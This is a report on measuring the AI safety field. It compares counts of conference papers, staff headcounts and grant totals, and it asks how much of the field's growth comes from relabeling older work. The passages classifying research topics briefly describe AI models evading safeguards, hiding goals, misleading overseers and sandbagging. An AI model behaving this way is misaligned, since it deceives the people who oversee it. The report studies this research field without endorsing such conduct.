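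| Safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Reliability | 31.0% | 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

The narrow study would keep 27 of every 100 papers that the broad study counted as safety. Even that may be too many, because the comparison uses classifications from the narrow study's first step, before its motivation test. Overall, 69 percent of the papers classified as safety in the first step passed that test. If the same rate held here, about 350 of the broad study's 1,882 papers would remain, or 19 percent. The true figure could be higher, because the broad study had already classified these papers as mainly about safety.

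There is real disagreement about whether the 583 reliability papers count as AI safety. They cover robustness, uncertainty and explaining narrower models, and would include the road-sign group's papers on fog. Someone who thinks robustness has always been part of safety can add them back, which raises the overlap to 58 percent.

Scope explains much less about the 604 papers in general machine learning. The narrow study found no focus on safety, ethics or reliability in them. Silva and Oduro say that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, for example in conservative reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to avoid choices about which it has little data. One model or the other may also have misclassified some of them. Either way, nearly a third of the papers that the broad study counted as safety were included because of how their wording was interpreted, and debating the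 proper limits of the field would not settle how to classify them.

The two studies' classifications matched much more closely for ethics. The narrow study also classified 81 percent of the broad study's ethics papers as ethics. The uncertainty is therefore specific to safety and is greatest at the machine learning conferences where most safety papers appear.

The broad study misses many of the papers in the narrow one. The narrow study's first step classified 3,172 papers as safety, but only about 680 of these appear in the matched set among papers that Roytburg and Miller had filed under safety, ethics or explainability. Part of the shortfall arises because Roytburg and Miller had no data from NeurIPS or ICML for 2025, and because about a fifth of their papers from the shared conferences did not match by title. Even allowing for these gaps, their filters probably missed more than half of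 the narrow safety papers. As a measure of narrow safety work, the broad study has low recall as well as low precision, so multiplying its total by 27 percent would not give the number of narrow papers.

The comparison shows how much a count can change with the definition. It does not show that 73 percent of broadly defined safety papers are relabeled, because Gemini 2.5 Flash applied the label and the researchers may never have used it.

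### Growth from year to year

Both narrow studies show slow growth up to 2022 and very fast growth after 2023. The table gives the number of safety papers, with their share of all accepted papers in brackets.

| Year | Silva and Oduro | Conference tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Not covered | 9 (0.3%) |
| 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2021–2022 | 126 (0.7%) | 79 (0.8%) |
| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
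| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
| 2026 | Not covered | 999 (8.3%), before NeurIPS |

The conferences grew quickly, so the shares are more informative than the totals. In Silva and Oduro's data, the number of safety papers rose 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the share rose about 13-fold. The early figures are so small that a small number of misclassified papers would change these multiples considerably. With 17 more safety papers in 2020, for example, the 38-fold rise would have been 25-fold.

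Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same years and stayed between 5 and 7 percent of the total. A fixed definition counts a fairness paper as ethics whatever its label, so the steady share doesn't show whether relabeling occurred. It does suggest that fairness researchers did not leave their subject for safety in large numbers.

Silva and Oduro's motivation test bears more directly on relabeling. They report that the share of papers confirmed as safety is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the share that passed the first step in every year, and they take this as evidence that the trend is real. But a constant gap has a much larger proportional effect when the share is small. With a gap of 1.5 points, the first-step share would have risen fourfold, from 2.0 percent in 2020 to 7.9 percent in 2025, while the confirmed share rose 13-fold.

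The remaining difference comes from the motivation score. On the same assumption, safety was a main goal of only about a quarter of the papers on safety topics in 2020, compared with about four-fifths in 2025. Researchers may have come to care more about safety. They may also have learned to mention it in their abstracts. The classifier reads only the title and abstract, so a group could move its paper from "side note" to "co-equal goal" by rewriting the abstract without changing the experiments. The narrow definition excludes papers about road signs, but it is less effective at excluding papers about language models that have been reworded in this way.

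ETO's broad count grew 312 percent between 2018 and 2023, while safety remained about 2 percent of AI research. ETO has published three overlapping sets of figures, which are not fully consistent. An earlier release reported about 30,000 articles for 2017–2022, and a later one reported 45,000 for 2018–2023. If only the window had changed, 2023 would have to account for more than 15,000 articles, more than a third of the later total.

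ETO reported an especially large jump in 2023. But its database takes time to collect recent publications, so each release adds papers to years that an earlier release had already counted. Some of the apparent jump may come from those additions. The lag can also make growth look too slow, because the most recent year in any release is the least complete.

The latest release covers 2019–2024 and includes 11,829 articles with an American author, 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The American share was 40 percent in the first release and 30 percent in the second. Thirty percent of the second release's 45,000 articles is 13,500, so the number of American articles fell when the window moved forward, even though the latest release shows American output rising by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. A change in the underlying data probably explains the fall.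 ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a revision of the records that link authors to organizations and countries. Comparisons between countries are therefore reliable only within a single release.

### What the papers are about

In its first release, ETO highlighted some prominent, fast-growing groups of safety papers. Their themes were data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (recognizing inputs unlike those seen in training). All five had established names before 2023, and none is mainly about catastrophic risk. These groups are examples of what the broad definition includes, but because ETO selected them as highlights, they don't show how common each theme is.

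Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's narrow count, 72 percent deal with interpretability (761), red-teaming (422) or training models to behave as intended (398). In 2020 more than half of the 34 papers were about understanding models, and about six were about attacking, testing or constraining them. By 2025 that second group had grown to some 770 papers, about 60 percent of the total. Much of the narrow field's growth is therefore in work on attacking language models and defending them against attacks, most of which is redirection.

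Interpretability also grew in absolute terms, from about 19 papers to more than 400, including a few on monitoring. These papers are hard to classify because some researchers study a model's inner workings to catch a deceptive system and others do it out of scientific curiosity, and the loose rule for this topic includes both. Only 2 percent of the interpretability abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, but that figure leaves out catastrophic risk, so it doesn't show how many of the papers were motivated by it.

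The four topics most closely tied to catastrophic risk are control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biological risk. Control research is about how to get useful work from a model that may be trying to evade its safeguards. Research on scheming and deception aims to detect models that hide their goals or mislead their overseers. Both narrow studies assigned each safety paper one main topic, so their counts can be compared.

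| Main topic | Silva and Oduro | Conference tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 9 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 55 |
| Biological risk | 1 | 3 |
| All four | 28 of 2,182 (1.3%) | 101 of 2,328 (4.3%) |

The tracker's share is more than three times as large, although it covers fewer conferences. Silva and Oduro's collection includes nearly all of the tracker's papers from 2020 to 2025. If the two studies had sorted those papers the same way, the tracker could have found at most 28 on these topics in those years, plus some of its nine safety papers from 2019. At least 64 of its 101 must therefore come from 2026 or from a difference in sorting.

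The tracker includes 999 papers from 2026, 43 percent of its total, and dangerous-capability evaluations and work on scheming were still new to these conferences. But 2026 alone could account for the gap only if at least 6 percent of that year's safety papers were on the four topics, compared with 1.3 percent in Silva and Oduro's data up to 2025. That increase would be large, though possible in a young field.

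Different topic lists probably explain part of the gap. Silva and Oduro gave their classifier 19 topics, two more than the tracker's 17. The extra topics were "harm and trustworthiness evaluations", with 91 papers, and "auditing and third-party evaluation", with 13. A test of whether a model would help someone make a weapon could go under either of these, but in the tracker it would have to go under another topic. Dangerous-capability evaluations would lose the most papers to the extra topics, and they account for 44 of the 73 extra papers in the tracker. Scheming accounts for another 20, but neither extra topic is an obvious substitute for it, so later papers are a likelier explanation for that difference.

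Silva and Oduro treat their 28 papers as the field's entire output on catastrophic risk, which is too strict. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a virus would go under "safeguards" (124 papers), and a method for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors would go under "scalable oversight" (113 papers). Either could be catastrophic-risk work by any reasonable standard. The 28 papers are better read as a minimum, and the 2,182 as a loose maximum for this set of conferences. The true number can't be determined from the classifications.

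### Who wrote the new papers

The tracker also checked the safety papers for connections to safety organizations, training programs and funders. It searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names from a list of these groups, and a language model reviewed every match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text could be retrieved had one, or 16 percent.

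Papers with a connection to the listed organizations rose from five to 150. Papers without one rose from four to 804, about 85 percent of the total increase. The makers estimate that they missed around 10 percent of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 share of connected papers only from 16 to about 17 percent. The 2019 share is not very informative by itself, because one paper more or less would change it by 11 percentage points.

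Across all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a connection. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Open Philanthropy is credited as a funder in 120 papers, and no other philanthropic funder is credited in more than ten.

Some of the 804 papers without a connection may be relabeled work. Others will come from robustness researchers who have turned to language models, or from doctoral students who chose alignment as their first subject and so had nothing to relabel. A paper with a connection is not necessarily about catastrophic risk, since a single coauthor from Google DeepMind was enough to count as a connection. The figures show that a headcount of safety organizations would miss most of the people who now write narrowly defined safety papers.

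ETO's figures by country support the same conclusion about the broad definition. Between 2019 and 2024, safety articles grew by 66 percent in the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety, compared with 119 percent in Britain, 365 percent in China and 1,481 percent in India. The ten companies that published the most include the engineering company Robert Bosch, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Manufacturers have good reason to study whether the software in their products keeps working in bad conditions, and ETO counts such studies as safety research.

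Roytburg and Miller's coauthor data is weak evidence that few ethics researchers have moved into safety. They found that 83 percent of collaborations joined two people from the same field, but they assigned people to fields by the keywords in their papers. Coauthors share papers, so the method itself produces part of this separation. Two people who had written everything together, for example, would always be assigned to the same field.

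### Work that never reaches the count

These studies classify what a paper is about at one moment. Detecting relabeling would require following the same researchers over time. A study could take everyone whose papers from 2020 to 2022 fell into the reliability class, see how their later papers are classified, and compare the research questions in the earlier and later papers. It would also help to classify each abstract twice, once as written and once with every mention of safety deleted. If a paper's class changed, its original classification depended on those mentions. None of the four studies did either, though the conference records contain the names and abstracts needed for both.

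The three conference studies also leave out most preprints, company reports and posts on specialist forums. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled their 1,780 safety papers, they added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because much recent safety work never goes through ordinary peer review. ETO's database includes preprints but not forum posts, and ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac warns that companies and armed forces may never publish some of their research. The Almanac also excludes articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract.

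Work on the topics closest to catastrophic risk seems especially likely to be missing from conference counts. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 22 outputs on control. Silva and Oduro found two control papers in six years at ten conferences, and the tracker found nine in eight years at three conferences. The review's website lists 13 papers on testing models for deception, seven on testing them for scheming and nine on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Some of these papers may have appeared at conferences, but the lists suggest conference counts capture only a small part of this research.

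The missing work affects the field's measured growth as well as its measured size. If a researcher posted six studies of deceptive models on a forum in 2021 and published six new ones at NeurIPS in 2025, a conference count would rise from zero to six even though her subject, label and output hadn't changed. Researchers who changed where they publish could therefore raise the narrow count without any relabeling or new effort against catastrophic risk.

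## Counts of people and money

Counts of staff and grants include work that never becomes a conference paper, but their compilers must decide which organizations belong to the field. The headcount of 1,100 comes from Stephen McAleese, who published a first count in 2022 and a larger one, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, in 2025.

### A list of organizations

McAleese found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool. He then checked each one's website, team page, LinkedIn and recent outputs, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at its number of full-time equivalents. For 2022 he estimated about 300 people on technical research and 100 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. For 2025 he estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The largest technical entries are Britain's AI Security Institute (the former AI Safety Institute) with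 50 people, Anthropic with 40, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, with 31.

He also fitted curves to the yearly figures from 2010 to 2025. Technical organizations grew by 24 percent a year and their staff by 21 percent, doubling the staff in a little over three and a half years. He reports 30 percent a year for non-technical work, although he fitted a straight line, which has no constant percentage rate. His two headline counts imply faster growth, since they rose from 300 to 600 and from 100 to 500 in three years, or by 26 and 71 percent a year.

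The two counts differ slightly in what they cover. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and expressly excluded bias and the safety of self-driving cars. When a reader asked about the scope of the new count, he replied that it covered many kinds of risk from misalignment and misuse, and that most of the technical staff worked on subjects such as alignment, jailbreaks and robustness. This definition is still fairly narrow but looser than the first, which would tend to raise the 2025 count. However, the 2022 total included about 80 people outside the listed organizations, many of them independent researchers, and the 2025 tables have no such entry, which would tend to lower it.

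### Today's staff projected into the past

McAleese did not have yearly staff figures for each organization, so he assumed that each one had always been as large as it was in 2025. His model therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010. One reader recalled at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. In his 2022 post, he had instead assumed that each organization started with one person and grew steadily.

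The growth rate depends more on which of these assumptions is used than on who belongs on the list. The table applies both assumptions to the technical organizations in McAleese's corrected 2025 list.

| Assumption | 2016 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every organization always had its present staff | 108 | 386 | 604 |
| Every organization began with one person and grew steadily | about 34 | about 160 | 604 |

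Under the first assumption, the technical field grew by 56 percent between 2022 and 2025. Under the second, it almost quadrupled. Actual growth was probably between these figures, since few organizations start at full size or grow in a straight line. McAleese's 2022 count of 300 also falls between the two estimates for that year, and it has the advantage of having been made at the time.

The table also bears on another reader's criticism. The new post estimated that there were more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the old one had estimated fewer than 50. The reader argued that if McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, he was probably still missing many, and the true total might be 50 to 100 percent higher. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff in 2025. McAleese answered that he had added organizations and changed his assumption about their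 past size. The changed assumption is enough to explain the whole revision for 2016, because the longer list gives only about 34 people under the old assumption. The revisions are therefore poor evidence that the field is larger than he thinks, though it may well be.

Listing Apart Research twice had a smaller effect. The organization, which runs research sprints and projects, appeared once with 10 people and again with 40. After a reader pointed this out, McAleese replaced the two rows with one row of 30 people, and his total for active organizations fell from 620 to 604. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, still appears in both tables, with 5 technical staff in one and 20 non-technical staff in the other. Those entries may correctly divide its work, or they may also count some people twice.

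Organizations founded in 2023 or later employ 243 of the 604 technical staff, or 40 percent, and this count doesn't depend on any assumption about the past. The British institute, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire account for 110 of them. Some of these people surely came from older safety teams, so 243 is not the number of newcomers to the field. But a new institute that hires 50 people to test models for dangerous abilities is hard to describe as a relabeled older group.

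### Who gets onto the list

An academic who works on technical safety raised the same objection as 80,000 Hours, that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* covers only self-described safety organizations, so it misses people in university departments, in Chinese institutes or in groups that call themselves "responsible AI". McAleese accepted the point and gave the example of a person who describes herself as a language model researcher and divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. His total does not include her, even as half a person.

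The rule therefore excludes both real safety work that lacks the label and older work that has only recently acquired it. To be counted, the road-sign group would have to present itself as a safety group prominently enough for McAleese to find it and think its contribution significant. Adding a sentence to its papers would not be enough.

Relabeling could most easily have happened in university groups, which supply roughly 125 of the 604 active technical staff, including 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which dates from 2018. Even if half of those 125 had changed only their label, removing them would lower the technical total by about a tenth. Undercounting is probably the larger error. McAleese said in a comment on the post *What happened to the ‘only 400 people work in AI safety/governance’ number* that he suspected academic safety work had grown faster than the new organizations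 his estimates are based on. If so, both his total and his growth rate are too low, though some of that academic growth could itself be relabeling.

For non-technical work, McAleese's 2025 table lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge. A staff member commented that the centre covers a very broad range of governance, ethics and humanities topics, and that maybe a quarter of its work concerned the governance of highly advanced AI. McAleese said he had tried to estimate the relevant fraction for each organization but might have set some too high. In 2022, after similar objections, he had settled on about four people for the centre. His count therefore rose from about 4 to 25, while the staff member's estimate would put the 2025 figure at about 6.

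The same doubt applies to several other entries, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 people each. These institutes may not have relabeled anything themselves, since McAleese chose to count their staff under AI safety. Organizations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 people in his non-technical table, nearly three times the 100 he counted that year. Some of them have grown, but much of the apparent fivefold growth must come from listing more organizations and counting a larger fraction of their staff.

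The table also shows real growth. It includes 85 people at three government bodies created since 2022: 50 at the European AI Office, 25 on the policy side of the British institute and 10 at its American counterpart. Whether all of them belong in the table depends on the definition of AI safety, because an official who applies a general AI law may work on transparency rules or on catastrophic risk.

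As another sign of growth, McAleese found 45 researchers in 2022 who had tagged their Google Scholar profiles with "AI governance", and by 2025 there were over 300. Researchers choose their own tags and can easily add one without changing their work. The increase shows that the label has become more attractive, but it would look the same whether people had moved into the subject or only renamed what they did.

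### Safety staff at the large companies

Readers were most surprised by the small numbers for the leading AI companies. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. McAleese had used research agendas and publications, and counted teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He conceded that he might be underestimating the numbers at fast-growing companies, and that many employees who sometimes work on safety could add up to a considerable effort.

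Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted roughly 373 full-time staff focused on making AI safe at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. They made up 3.4 percent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

Six months earlier, McAleese had listed 15 technical and 10 governance staff at OpenAI. The company cannot plausibly have increased its safety staff eightfold in that time, so most of the gap must come from what each count includes. Mentat points out that Olson does not define "safety" for the total, although alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. McAleese counts 105 people across all four companies. Replacing that figure with Olson's 373 would raise the total for the whole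 field from 1,100 to nearly 1,400.

Counts of safety staff only occasionally separate those concerned with catastrophic risk from the rest. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The estimate came from one person with strong views about his former employer, but it illustrates how a total can mislead. If a company loses 10 people who study loss of control and hires 30 who handle abuse reports, its safety staff grows by 20 even though fewer of them study loss of control.

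### What the philanthropic totals contain

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest private funder of AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Fieldbuilding means training, events, mentoring and other ways to bring people into the subject. Biosecurity is counted separately, at more than $150 million by September 2026.

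The same funder's support for technical AI safety alone has grown faster than its wider total. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million for technical safety in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. That is a 241 percent increase in funding. If both documents define technical safety the same way, everything else in the wider total grew by 59 percent, from $122 million to $194 million. Technical safety's share of the total would then have risen from 27 to 45 percent, and it would account for most of that year's growth.

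Manifund, a platform for charitable projects, collects figures for other funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which it keeps up to date. The table combines these figures with Coefficient's own.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion, projected | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly AI, with some biosecurity and other causes |
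| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $200 million, an earlier target | Mainly recommendations to other donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | For 2026, all its causes, including animal welfare |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million, an estimate | Biological and cyber defenses, model safety, effects on young people |

Adding up a column like this counts some money twice. Longview advises wealthy donors, so a grant can appear both in its total and in a donor's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a clearer example of how growth can mislead. It nearly doubled in 2026 because someone who already gave to the field began giving through this fund too. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, was its only funder until that year, when he was joined by Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main sources of Coefficient's money. In the main 2026 round, Tallinn is providing $34.1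 million, almost exactly the previous year's total, and Moskovitz is providing $29 million.

Some totals also combine AI with other causes. Of the $34 million that the fund recommended in 2025, about $29 million went to organizations working mainly on AI. Longview directed over $75 million across all its causes that year, including $60 million for AI, so using the total would overstate its AI contribution by a quarter. The OpenAI Foundation groups its safety work under "AI resilience", and by November 2026 it had not published a list of the grants it was completing in June. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much of its $250 million is for controlling models and how much is for other work, such as protecting teenagers from chatbots.

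Public databases of grants can be more misleading than the funders' summaries. Manifund counted $409 million in public grants for 2025 from two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for opportunities in global catastrophic risk. The same funds' listings for 2026 were incomplete in the autumn and totaled only $287 million, although Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million in August alone. The database was missing Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever for AI safety, $160 million. Grants also move between years or categories after publication, and the 2025 total of the catastrophic-risk fund dropped from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks.

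Manifund's *Trace* is a bigger collection, covering thousands of grants, but AI software assigned most of its cause labels, and its makers warn that these labels may be inaccurate. Some of the totals for funders that don't report their giving are guesses. Filtering *Trace* for "AI safety" would raise the same problem of precision and recall as classifying papers.

### Five grants under two readings

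Coefficient has announced few enough large grants since it changed its name that the largest can be examined individually. The table's broad reading includes every grant made in the name of AI safety, while the narrow reading includes only grants for research that directly addresses how to align or control powerful systems.

| Recipient and purpose | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, a new organization for alignment research | $160 million | $160 million |
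| Redwood Research, for work such as AI control | $70 million | $70 million |
| Epoch AI, for benchmarks, data and the economics of AI | $68 million | None |
| Kairos, for training and incubating people and groups | $50 million | None |
| An institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety | $10 million | None |
| Total | $358 million | $230 million |

The narrow total is 64 percent of the broad one, but the right share depends mostly on how fieldbuilding is classified. Kairos aims to bring more talented people into AI safety, and if most of them end up working on loss of control, its $50 million is indirect spending on catastrophic risk. Counting Kairos and the mathematicians' institute raises the narrow total to $290 million, or 81 percent. But if the same people later appear in a headcount or in the budgets of the organizations that hire them, adding all these figures together counts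 the same effort several times.

Epoch AI is harder to classify. Coefficient Giving values it as a public source of truth on where AI is heading, which a government needs when deciding when to act on catastrophic risk. An investor choosing between chip makers can use the same data. As with the capability benchmarks discussed earlier, whether Epoch's work counts as safety work depends on the decisions people base on it, and Coefficient Giving makes the grant before anyone knows what those decisions will be.

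None of the five lines is an obvious case of relabeling. No recipient is an older fairness or robustness group that now describes its work as safety, and the disputed $128 million pays for information and recruitment. But the funder or the recipient chose to publicize these grants, and the more than 200 smaller technical grants in 2025 may include some to university groups that changed their proposals more than their research.

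Multi-year grants also make the totals look larger than a year's work. Redwood's grant covers two years, Epoch's three and Kairos's two. Together they total $188 million, or about $83 million a year. If Coefficient records each grant in full when it commits the money, its total will jump in a year with several long grants and may fall the next year, even though the recipients keep spending at the same rate.

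More money does not always mean more people. Coefficient Giving has encouraged recipients to ask for bigger budgets for computing power and for higher salaries, since they compete for staff with AI companies, some of which pay safety researchers millions of dollars a year. Suppose a team of ten has a budget of $3 million in 2024 and $6 million in 2026, and spends the increase on pay and computing. The team may get more done, but it still has ten people. A funder who assumed that the team had doubled in size would overestimate how crowded the field is.

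### Government money

Government totals mix purposes even more than philanthropic ones. Britain's £100 million, for example, can't be assigned to either bias or loss of control, because its institute's remit covered both. Individual programs are easier to classify. The British institute's Alignment Project has a fund of over £27 million for the narrow purpose its name describes.

Only part of the £27 million is public money. According to Manifund, the backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, and nobody has published how much each gave. Adding the full sum to totals for philanthropy and for companies would therefore count part of it twice. Similarly, Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the $20 million for the US National Science Foundation's 2023 and 2024 safety program.

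A newer American program, AI Forge, funds university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance through one-year awards of about $1.5 million. The defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run it with the government's AI standards center. Control research is closely related to catastrophic risk, while robustness research could include the work the road-sign group already does. To see how the money is split between the two, an analyst would need the list of winning projects, not just the program's total.

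### Why company budgets are hardest to count

AI companies probably spend more on safety than all the foundations together, but there is no total that outsiders can check. A rough estimate is the number of staff multiplied by the cost per person. If each person costs a company $600,000 a year, the 15 technical researchers whom McAleese lists at OpenAI cost $9 million, and the 200 people in Olson's count cost $120 million. Neither figure includes computing power. Most of the difference between them comes from disagreement over what counts as a safety job.

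Better access to the accounts would help only partly, because one budget can pay for several kinds of work. Consider an invented chatbot company that spends $100 million a year on "safety":

- Content moderation costs $40 million.
- Training the model to refuse harmful requests costs $25 million.
- Legal compliance costs $20 million.
- Tests for dangerous abilities cost $10 million.
- Alignment research costs $5 million.

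The last two lines are catastrophic-risk work, so the narrow total is at least $15 million. But the moderation team may maintain one filter that blocks both slurs and instructions for growing a virus, and refusal training covers insults as well as weapons. If a tenth of the moderation and refusal training lines concerns catastrophic harm, the narrow total is $21.5 million, and if half does, it is $47.5 million. Accountants could reasonably defend either figure, because the same engineers and software serve both purposes.

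Growth in the safety budget is even easier to misread. If the company's users and moderation costs both double, the budget rises to $140 million while the work on dangerous abilities and alignment stays the same. A new law may also require more lawyers and reports, so the company can truthfully say it is spending more on safety without doing more of this work.

Published research offers an indirect measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates safety's share of what AI companies publish, but calls the link between that share and its underlying question dubious. Companies have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret and good reasons to publicize safety research, so the share of safety papers could rise just because companies stopped publishing their other work.

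Anthropic has proposed reporting computing power instead. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how a company allocates its computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Safety accounted for about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

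That figure is useful because it comes from records of what machines did, but it covers only one week and is a share of an undisclosed total. If capability research doubled while safety research stayed the same, the share would fall to about 3 percent. The figure also leaves out people's time. A theorist who spends a year working on alignment on paper uses far less computing power than a team that retrains a moderation filter every night.

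Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how companies could keep such records for every job: the type of work, who ran it, which model and data it used, and how many hours of processor time it took. An auditor could then examine the work itself instead of relying on the team's name. However, they designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI development, so it separates capability research from everything else. In their example of a slowdown, capability research takes 20 percent of a company's computing power and serving customers takes 51 percent. Because the work outside capability research is not all safety research, companies would have to divide it further to measure safety spending.

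## Evidence on motive: grant calls, renamed organizations and earlier cases in science

Counts of papers, staff and grants don't show why people call their work AI safety. Ren and colleagues suggest that some researchers do it to appeal to grantmakers, even when their results mainly make models more capable. They add that people often accept anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as relevant to safety. Silva and Oduro attribute the shift of attention from AI ethics to AI safety to political and monetary influence. Neither paper tests its explanation, since Ren and colleagues measured benchmark scores, and Silva and Oduro classified abstracts. Testing either one would require a case in which outsiders can read the funder's wording, see who won grants, and look up the winners' earlier work.

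### A grant program with "safe" in its name

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, issued a call for proposals titled *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* on 27 February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine learning component, such as a car that has learned to recognize pedestrians. NSF planned to fund about nine projects a year in 2023 and 2024, partly with Open Philanthropy's money.

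NSF listed robustness first among the kinds of safety it wanted. It also named reliability under uncertainty or human error, resilience to rare extreme events, and safe behavior in unfamiliar settings. In a few phrases of the call, NSF also said it wanted to prevent systems from competently pursuing an objective nobody intended, and it invited work on inspecting a model's internal logic for behavior that ordinary testing would miss. Studies of deceptive models and studies of recognizing road signs in fog could therefore both have qualified.

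NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so work on road signs altered with stickers was not eligible for funding. This is surprising because Hendrycks and colleagues had made deliberate attacks central to robustness in their 2021 agenda. NSF also refused proposals that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better scores on standard tasks. This amounts to a rule against safetywashing, and NSF wrote it more than a year before Ren and colleagues published their experiment.

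Other rules required specific wording. Every title had to begin with "SLES", the program's initials, and every project description needed a section headed "Safety Plan". NSF returned proposals that lacked that section without reading them. Some applicants also borrowed wording that wasn't required. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, a later award's abstract on CPS-VO, a website for researchers in the field, repeats almost word for word NSF's complaint about testing systems on a fixed set of examples, but changes "high-stakes" environments to "complex" ones. So the money affected how these researchers wrote. But applicants to any program echo its call, and the shared wording doesn't show whether they were studying a different question the year before.

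NSF announced the first 11 projects in 2023, at a total cost of $10.9 million. Seven are about robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines. A team at the University of Virginia, for example, looks for rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improves the software. Two projects develop general methods, one for learning by trial and error and one for detecting unfamiliar data. The other two deal with generative models. Harvard researchers want mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behavior, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois is writing algorithms to check such models' output, partly to prevent bias and discrimination. None of NSF's 11 summaries mentions weapons, loss of control or extinction.

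NSF's awards fit its call well. The mismatch is in the philanthropic records. Open Philanthropy filed its $5 million contribution under potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence, so the money counts as spending on catastrophic risk in a database of grants, although most of the projects it helped pay for are about machines such as cars and robots. NSF described a more ordinary aim, which was to give software developers the kind of safety culture that civil engineers already have, according to GovCIO's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. The same article puts NSF's AI spending in fiscal 2023 at over $800 million. The first round was worth less than 1.4 percent of that, though a grant of several hundred thousand dollars can still matter a great deal to one laboratory.

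### What the winners had studied before

The best-documented winner is Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had been working for years on out-of-distribution detection, the recognition of unfamiliar inputs. When she presented her first algorithms for it, some colleagues openly wondered whether the problem was worth solving, according to the university's L&S Magazine. The table, based mainly on dated news items on her university page, shows what she and her funders called her projects within about a year.

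| Date | Source of money | Name of the work |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence | Safe AI research |
| December 2022 | Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Human-Aligned Learning in the Open World |
| June 2023 | NSF, Robust Intelligence program | Foundations of Human-Centered Machine Learning in the Wild |
| June 2023 | Office of Naval Research | Out-of-distribution detection |
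| 2023 | NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild |

The titles of Sharon Li's two NSF projects are nearly identical, except that "Human-Centered" has become "Safety-Aware". The change looks like a clear case of relabeling, but according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *CS Professor Sharon Li wins NSF CAREER award* (2023), the first aim of the human-centered project was already what Li calls "strong safety", meaning awareness of unknowns. She had also received funding for "safe AI research" before ChatGPT came out. The new program gave her a reason to move a word she already used from the summary into the title.

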